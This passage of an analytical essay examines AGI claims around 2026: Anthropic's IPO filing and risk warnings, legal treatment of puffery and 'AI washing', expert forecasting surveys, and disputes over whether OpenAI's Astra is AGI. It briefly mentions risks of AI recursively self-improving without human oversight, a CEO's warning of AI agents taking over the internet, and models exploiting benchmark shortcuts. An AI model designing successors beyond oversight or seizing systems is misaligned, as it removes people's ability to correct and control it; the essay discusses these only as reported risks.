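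The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does so much of the work of building its successors that progress accelerates sharply. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. But in an amended version of the filing, summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company said it had not found that any current model had passed its internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress, though a future one might do so soon. It did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and it admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice accelerations. Anthropic also warned in the filing that models trained by other models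 could inherit flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic would hardly describe its models this way if it believed they already matched people across the whole range of cognitive work. But it expects to reach the threshold soon, so the threshold is not a sign that the goal is distant. On this evidence, Anthropic sincerely expects rapid progress.

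### What Anthropic's chief executive said that autumn

Dario Amodei was more specific in public than his company was in its prospectus. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. The corresponding risk factor in the prospectus is that models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, with no date given. A lawyer would advise leaving out the date whether or not Amodei believed it, so the omission is little evidence of his sincerity either way. But investors who read only the prospectus would not have learned his time frame.

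The difference is clearer on slowing down development. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised, without conditions, to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces his message, which also said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Investors already had the prospectus by then. According to Mowshowitz, it shows that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will pace development only if the rest of the industry does.

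Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the danger in the filing, compared with its usual statements. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and evasively, and mostly treats misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem. Journalists used to other companies' prospectuses found the same document astonishing. Both reactions are reasonable, because the warnings were extreme for a prospectus even though they were milder than Anthropic's usual ones.

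The warnings did not put buyers off. Anthropic had proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and sold the shares at $83. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investors may have ignored the warnings as legal routine or, as critics of the industry would expect, taken them as proof of the product's power.

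Anthropic's spending plans are stronger evidence of what it believes than the adjectives it uses. By 10 November it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about twenty years of revenue at the rate of the first nine months of 2026, when it took in $33.2 billion. Anthropic would not have signed these contracts without expecting enormous growth. They also give it a lasting need to persuade others to expect that growth, because much of the money is due between now and 2045 and will have to come from future sales or new capital.

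### Puffery and AI washing

Executives can be optimistic outside a prospectus with little legal risk. Investors who sue over a speech or an interview normally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, so executives who believe what they say are fairly safe. American courts also treat vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on.

A federal appeals court applied the test in *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009). Shareholders of JPMorgan Chase had sued the bank over its dealings with Enron, an energy company that had collapsed. They pointed out that the bank had called its risk management "highly disciplined" and claimed to set the standard for integrity. The court ruled against the shareholders, finding these statements too general to mislead an investor.

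A claim that AGI is near is more like the bank's claim of integrity than like a profit figure. AGI has so many definitions that a plaintiff would first have to establish which one the speaker meant. Vague claims therefore carry less legal risk than specific ones. An executive is safer saying that a model has ushered in a new era than saying that it passes 90% of a stated set of tasks, although the second statement is far more useful for measuring the gap.

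Regulators have punished a more concrete kind of exaggeration called "AI washing", in which a company claims that its product uses AI when it doesn't, or that the AI is better than it is. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia told clients that it used machine learning on their data to pick investments, but it had never built such a system. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

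The case closest to a claim of human-level ability involved DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, objected that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Naming a profession exposed the company legally because it made the claim specific enough to check. A general claim to match human intelligence gives a regulator something less definite to test.

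These cases concern small firms and features that barely existed. They set no precedent for punishing a large laboratory that has a working product but makes an overconfident forecast.

### Whether talk of AGI steers policy

Some critics think the most valuable effect of AGI claims is political. They argue that legislators have little time and less technical knowledge, and that if they come to believe machines will soon match people at everything, they will worry first about catastrophe and losing a race with China. Rules for present products, such as hiring software that discriminates or chatbots that give wrong medical advice, would then seem trivial or even obstructive. In this view, companies benefit because those rules would cost them money immediately, while rules for future systems would cost little until the systems exist. Companies also become indispensable advisers to the government,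 because only they have seen the newest models.

Hanna and Bender's example, the House vote for a moratorium on state AI laws, fits this account but doesn't prove it. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that some people in Silicon Valley had made a version of the charge against Amodei, accusing him of exaggerating risks to help his business. He replied that some of his concerns could already be verified and that others would depend on the future.

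AGI talk does not seem to be only a way of avoiding regulation, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for limits on his own company's work. In September 2026 he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A real slowdown would be very expensive for Anthropic, which has $900.9 billion in commitments.

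Anthropic has given up little so far. Chief executives called for restraint while their companies went on releasing models, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 the day before it published its price range. A slowdown across the industry would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and it would be a smaller sacrifice for a company near the front than for one trying to catch up. Amodei's proposal concerns future models, so it does turn attention towards the future, as the critics predict. The proposal would be strong evidence against the critics only if Anthropic delayed a profitable model while its rivals carried on.

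In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to permit every lawful use of its models by the government, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its prospectus, the company told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or seek other suppliers.

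This dispute fits poorly with the claim that talk about future AI is meant to keep governments away from present products, since Anthropic chose an expensive fight over how a customer could use models it was already selling. But the government was punishing Anthropic for restrictions in a contract, not for predicting AGI. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its stated principles, but not whether its forecasts have helped it elsewhere.

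Claims of imminent AGI can also attract unwelcome political attention. If a company persuades a government that its product will decide the balance of power, the government has a reason to take control of the company. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus.

The claims also don't always support the same policy. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous". Tech Trenches attributes the reversal to OpenAI's market position. Altman expected AGI within years on both occasions, so his forecast alone can't explain which rules he wanted.

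## What experts forecast and how the forecasts turned out

Some people with no money in AI also expect human-level systems soon, which makes such forecasts harder to dismiss. The surveys do show that the heads of AI companies expect these systems sooner than most other experts do, but not that the other experts forecast better.

### The 76% figure

The figure that critics of the industry quote most often comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a long-established scientific society. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly at universities and 19% from people in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). Salvaggio (2025) quotes the main result in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, which is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

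Salvaggio's title goes further than this result. The question was about a method and gave no date, so a researcher who expected a new technique to produce AGI by 2030 could have answered "very unlikely", as could one who expected no AGI this century. The question also covered every current approach, but The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows it to language models.

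Respondents answered detailed questions only on the topics they picked. About 55% picked reasoning and 31% picked AI with a physical body. If the share who picked AGI was in that range, the 76% figure is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people.

University researchers also have something at stake. If scale is enough, the important work will happen at a few companies with computers that no university can afford. Many AAAI members built their careers on symbolic methods. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought a system would need to be at least half symbolic to reason at a human level. A few months later, language models from OpenAI and Google wrote proofs in ordinary language that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The majority seems to have been wrong, at least about competition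 mathematics.

### One survey, several dates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers since 2016 about when they expect human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of its 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues responded, 15% of those invited.

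The researchers asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the average probability they gave reached 50% only in 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the second group first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of the difficulties.

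A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. People asked for the year by which machine intelligence would be 50% likely gave a date 17 years away. Those asked how likely it was by certain fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. A company could therefore quote 2040 from this survey and a sceptic could quote 2116, both accurately.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. Here AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

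| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Non-physical work, at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |
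| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The last two rows are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and the median date if it happens is 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or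 lower.

### Company researchers and university researchers

None of these surveys appears to have published separate AGI dates for people in companies and people in universities. Grace and colleagues came closest by looking up whether a sample of participants worked in industry or academia and comparing this and other traits with their forecasts. Most traits made no statistically significant difference. The gap in dates they describe is between people who took their first degree in Asia and everyone else, with the first group expecting high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier. A large effect of employer would probably have shown up too, but a small one could have been missed.

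Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, however. The median industry researcher gave a 12.75% chance that the consequences would be extremely good, compared with 10% in academia. Both groups gave a 5% chance that they would be extremely bad.

Other surveys are less useful for comparing forecasts from people inside and outside the industry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI professionals, of whom only about 18 worked in industry, and compares when they wanted AGI built rather than when they expected it. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of economic forecasts (2026) put 52 "AI industry and policy experts" in a single group, so it can't isolate the effect of working for a company.

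The clearest divide is between AI company heads and almost everybody else. Murphy and colleagues say the vast majority of their panel's forecasts "fall far short" of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reports two explanations for the divide. Kristian Kersting, a German AI professor, says the companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University thinks optimists are more likely to join such companies.

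If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, ordinary researchers at those companies should also expect AGI early. The AI Impacts data show no sign of this, but their "industry" category includes many firms that aren't trying to build AGI. A much better test would be to survey staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and keep their answers secret from their employers.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked part-time for Google, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

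On some narrow tasks he was nearly right. In 2017 researchers at Stanford trained a network on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. In a later Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44%, and the clinics found 29% more cancers. By 2025 the American regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

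Demand for radiologists nevertheless grew. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Inflation accounts for most of that rise, but pay would probably not have kept up with prices if the profession were disappearing. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

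One reason is that radiologists do much more than read scans. They also decide which scan a patient needs, perform procedures, discuss results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over a share *s* of a job completely and left the rest unchanged, one person could do more work by a factor of

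1 ÷ (1 − s)

With s at 0.36, the factor is about 1.56, so even perfect software for reading scans would let one radiologist do the work of only 1.56. If doctors ordered 56% more scans as a result, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. The actual labor savings were smaller because most products detect only a few conditions, and many become less accurate at hospitals with different scanners or patients.

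Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his view of the technology, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists. A radiologist takes about a decade to train, so following that advice would have left hospitals short of staff by the mid-2020s.

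### Tests that AI passed early

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on three benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

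A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

penalty = (forecast probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. After the gold-medal performances of July 2025, the superforecasters' penalty was (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' was 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have got 0.25. The experts, who knew the field, did slightly better than the superforecasters, who were good at forecasting in general, but one event proves little about anyone's skill.

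Progress in programming also surprised the experts. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, according to a comment below the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and 14% would have meant solving two.

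The spring 2026 survey provides stronger evidence. The median expert predicted that the longest METR time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts also thought the horizon would most likely not reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which is less than a year even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. The experts were therefore in effect predicting a sharp slowdown.

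Researchers have not always been too cautious in forecasting when AI would do specific tasks. Of the 18 milestones that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and later years, respondents had moved 15 to later dates by 2022 and 2023. In 2023 they also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, but progress in mathematics since then makes that order look doubtful. Developers can often check proofs automatically and use the results for training, whereas a novel's becoming a bestseller depends on readers.

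### The company heads' record

Company heads rarely attach probabilities to their forecasts, which makes them hard to score. Some have nevertheless given dates that can be checked.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Roughly right |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong on the broad tests of that year |
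| Sam Altman, January 2025 | In 2025, AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | Partly right for programming, wrong for most other work |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and nearly all of it within a year | Too early |

The second and third verdicts are based on two results from autumn 2025. GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

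Anthropic's own account is evidence against Amodei's forecast about code. In October 2026, 19 months after he made it, the company told investors that its models wrote "much" of its code and that the share was rising. If the share was still rising, it couldn't yet have been nearly all of the code, even at a company with unusually good access to the best models. But Amodei was right that AI would soon write a great deal of programmers' code, so his forecast was less foolish than it sounded to many of them in early 2025.

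These famous examples can't show how often company heads are wrong, because failed predictions attract more attention than accurate ones. Hedged wording also makes some predictions hard to prove wrong. Barfield quotes Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". If it doesn't, he was not strictly wrong, since "could" is compatible with a probability of 5%, but listeners are likely to remember only the year.

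Salesmanship doesn't easily explain why some insiders forecast early dates for human-level AI. Shane Legg, later DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, wrote in 2011 that he expected it around 2028. DeepMind was then a year old and had nothing to sell. In 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He did not adjust his forecast to suit the market, though that doesn't make it right.

### Insiders with late dates and outsiders with early ones

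Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He said that agents lacked continual learning and weren't yet reliable enough to work like an employee. Four months later he wrote that coding agents had basically only started working in December. His longer forecast may still be right, but he had not expected such quick improvement in his own field.

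According to Barfield, Yann LeCun said in early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. His statement deserved some weight because Meta was spending billions on these models. He has since left to found a company that pursues a different approach, so the same statement now helps him raise money.

Some people outside the companies don't see a wide gap either. The superforecasters on the institute's panel, who have no obvious stake in AI, expect AGI three years earlier than the experts do, and expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who helped develop deep learning, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023, both warn that very powerful AI could arrive soon.

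Daniel Kokotajlo's early forecasts are even harder to attribute to financial motives. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will become so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group moved its dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It does depend on public interest in short timelines, but Kokotajlo plainly believed in them when he risked losing his shares.

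### Scores and effects

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's test scores, while well-known forecasts about jobs and companies have tended to overestimate its effects. Scores may have beaten expectations because a benchmark gives developers a fixed target with a scoring rule, so they can concentrate money and training on it, and one success is enough to set a record. The effects on work may have fallen short because employers need a system to work almost every time, on cases nobody prepared it for. Any part of a job that AI can't do also limits how much time it saves, as happened in radiology.

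A forecaster can be right about the technology and wrong about its consequences, as Hinton was. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake when they point to full radiology departments as proof that image-reading systems don't work.

The pattern has exceptions. The market for small freelance jobs, for example, was shrinking by early 2026 even though AI still failed at most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Forecasts of effects are also harder to check, because most concern the distant future. The institute's experts expect about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies to have a year's experience or less through 2040, the same share as in 2025. They also see a 5% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees will each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027.

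The experts have also begun to expect larger effects. The institute asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the general public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. If companies' claims about AGI were the main influence on these forecasts, the public should have been at least as impressed as the experts.

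## The claims of 2026 that AI has reached human level

Several prominent people declared in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, although the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it around 2050. Four academics made the most careful case, but the most famous claims came from executives at OpenAI and at Nvidia, which made the chips OpenAI used to train Astra.

### The argument in Nature

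In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen published a commentary in *Nature*. "By reasonable standards", they concluded, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

They argue from three premises. The first is that no person is an expert in everything, so a machine doesn't have to be one either. The second is that general intelligence requires breadth (competence in many fields) and depth (real skill within them), but not perfection. The third is that people should judge machines by the standards they apply to one another.

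Erika Johnson, who summarised the commentary for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think leading language models have already passed the Turing-test and expert tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the superhuman tier, which few people would pass.

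The premise about expertise is true, and it is a good objection to definitions that require AI to beat everyone at everything. But a person who knows no cardiology can study it and remember what she learns, while a model with frozen weights can keep what it learns only in notes. So the premise is a better defense of gaps in a system's knowledge than of an inability to fill them.

The premise about perfection is also right, since people make mistakes constantly. But it can be hard to tell a mistake from a missing ability. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories showed a missing ability. Yet a patient who can't form new memories because of a brain injury can still be plainly intelligent, even if he can no longer do his job. A lack of memory is therefore a better reason to deny that AI can replace workers than to deny that it is intelligent.

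The argument depends most on its weakest premise, the one about equal standards. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also plan a journey or notice that a friend is annoyed, because human abilities tend to go together. Machine abilities are less closely connected. In February 2026, when models could already solve olympiad problems, the best agent completed 4.2% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Giving a machine the same test as a person is fair, but the same result doesn't justify the same conclusion, because the abilities that examiners take for granted in people need to be tested separately in machines.

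*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The difference matters because a ten-year-old has general intelligence, but an AI that matched a ten-year-old at everything would fail most definitions of AGI. Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case that current systems have some general intelligence, but they don't show that these systems match adults across the full range of cognitive tasks.

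### The sceptics' reply

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered with a short piece in Nature and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, trusting benchmarks too much and ignoring how a system produces its answers.

Economic definitions of AGI are closer to the term's origins than the three critics suggest. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that weaker definitions spread as commercial incentives grew. The 2007 definition of intelligence they cite does emphasise a broad range of environments, but Gubrud's definition, ten years older, was about replacing people in industrial and military work.

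Their criticism of benchmarks has better support. They cite medical studies in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing, which suggests the models relied on shortcuts, but gave unstable answers after small changes to the questions. OpenAI later published a similar result for Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a version using 20 flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI created the newer version because of concerns that the older flaws had appeared in models' training data. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so prior exposure may explain only part of the difference.

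The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from AI. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and productivity and returns both depend on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do, so small gains don't by themselves show that AI falls short of human-level intelligence.

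The reply's most ambitious argument concerns mechanism. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason abstractly about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

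Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude from such cases that similar behaviour alone provides no insight into whether a system has judgement or can generalise reliably. This goes too far, because if behaviour revealed nothing about intelligence, people would have no grounds for attributing intelligence to one another. Both examples show that a narrow test can mislead, which is a reason for wider tests. Giving a pigeon other tasks can reveal what it has failed to grasp, and the models' overconfidence was visible in their answers.

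### The "AGI era"

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

At the same briefing, Brockman admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from a report in The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

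Brockman was also unsure which model was the first to reach AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". This undermines the evidence OpenAI presented for Astra. If the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already AGI, none of Astra's improvements was necessary for AGI, and if the next model is the first, Astra's results are not sufficient.

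Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he mentioned OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* adds that he wanted 400,000 of Nvidia's processors online. His post therefore advertised Nvidia's chips as well as stating his opinion. Roytburg describes the market as indifferent, so the post seems to have had little effect on Nvidia's shares.

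Huang had made the same claim in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, a definition he called perhaps "ridiculous", and asked how many years away it was. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to a transcript quoted in *Nvidia CEO declares we've achieved AGI*. TechSpot's *We've achieved AGI* (2026) quotes the qualification he then added: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever."

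On that reading, a program that launched one very popular app and went bankrupt a month later would be AGI, even if it could not keep a customer, train a colleague or do almost anything else that running a company involves. That standard is far lower than matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks. In September Huang gave no definition, so it is unclear whether he thought Astra had met the same standard or a higher one.

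### Astra and the available definitions

On 10 September the AGI Society, which publishes a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The only evidence on Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The Society's list also includes tests that need a body, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

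Another standard on the list comes from a bet Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Around the time of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. A few days later he credited Astra with one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

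| Standard | Evidence on Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A very wide range of topics and tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Good results in mathematics, programming, science and computer use | Yes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently (Chollet) | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | In small games |
| The median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | No test of the whole range | Plausible, but not shown |
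| A well-educated adult in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score | Unknown |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | 41.4% on AutomationBench, and no work that Epoch could use without revision | Not shown |
| Almost any industrial or military operation (Gubrud) | No test | Not shown |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Two at most, by Marcus's count | No |

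Astra clearly meets only the least demanding standard in the table. Nobody has tested it on several of the others, so it may meet some of them too. But Brockman and Huang claimed that AGI had arrived, so it was up to them to supply the evidence.

OpenAI's launch page gives little evidence that Astra has reached human level. Its tables compare Astra with five other AI models on about 40 tests, but none has a column for human scores. The page's main evidence of human parity is the ARC-AGI-3 result. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, OpenAI itself lists Astra at 61.2, behind three of Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored the highest of these, at 65.7, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1. If broad test performance made Astra AGI, then Claude Opus 5 was already AGI when Anthropic released it in July.

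TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. The launch page doesn't mention GDPval in its text or tables. The omission is surprising because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by such work and the company had advertised GPT-5.5's GDPval score. The page instead lists Astra's scores on internal design tasks (50.0%) and internal data science tasks (40.9%), without showing how professionals would score.

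OpenAI may have an innocent explanation for the missing comparison with experts, since it moved to an internal second version of GDPval. But a comparison on that version would have been the most relevant evidence OpenAI could offer for its own definition.

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), says the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

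### The AI effect and its opposite

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. The opposite is to weaken the definition of AGI until an existing system meets it. Either one lets people keep the same opinion about whether AI has reached human level, regardless of what AI can do.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, criticizes Marcus for judging Astra by the ten tasks in his bet after he had helped to develop the 2025 definition based on human intelligence tests. It says several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. One of them is to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help. Hardly anyone can do that, so failing it doesn't place an AI below ordinary human level. But Marcus agreed to the tasks almost two years before Astra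 existed, so he didn't invent a harder test in response to it. He used the more demanding of two standards he already had, and nobody had published a score for Astra on the other.

The reply in Nature is a clearer case of the AI effect. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that language models have solved open mathematical problems, but still describe them as increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations. They say that flexible and reliable performance in the real world would count in favour of general intelligence. But if a system achieved that, they could still use their argument about mechanism to call it an approximation.

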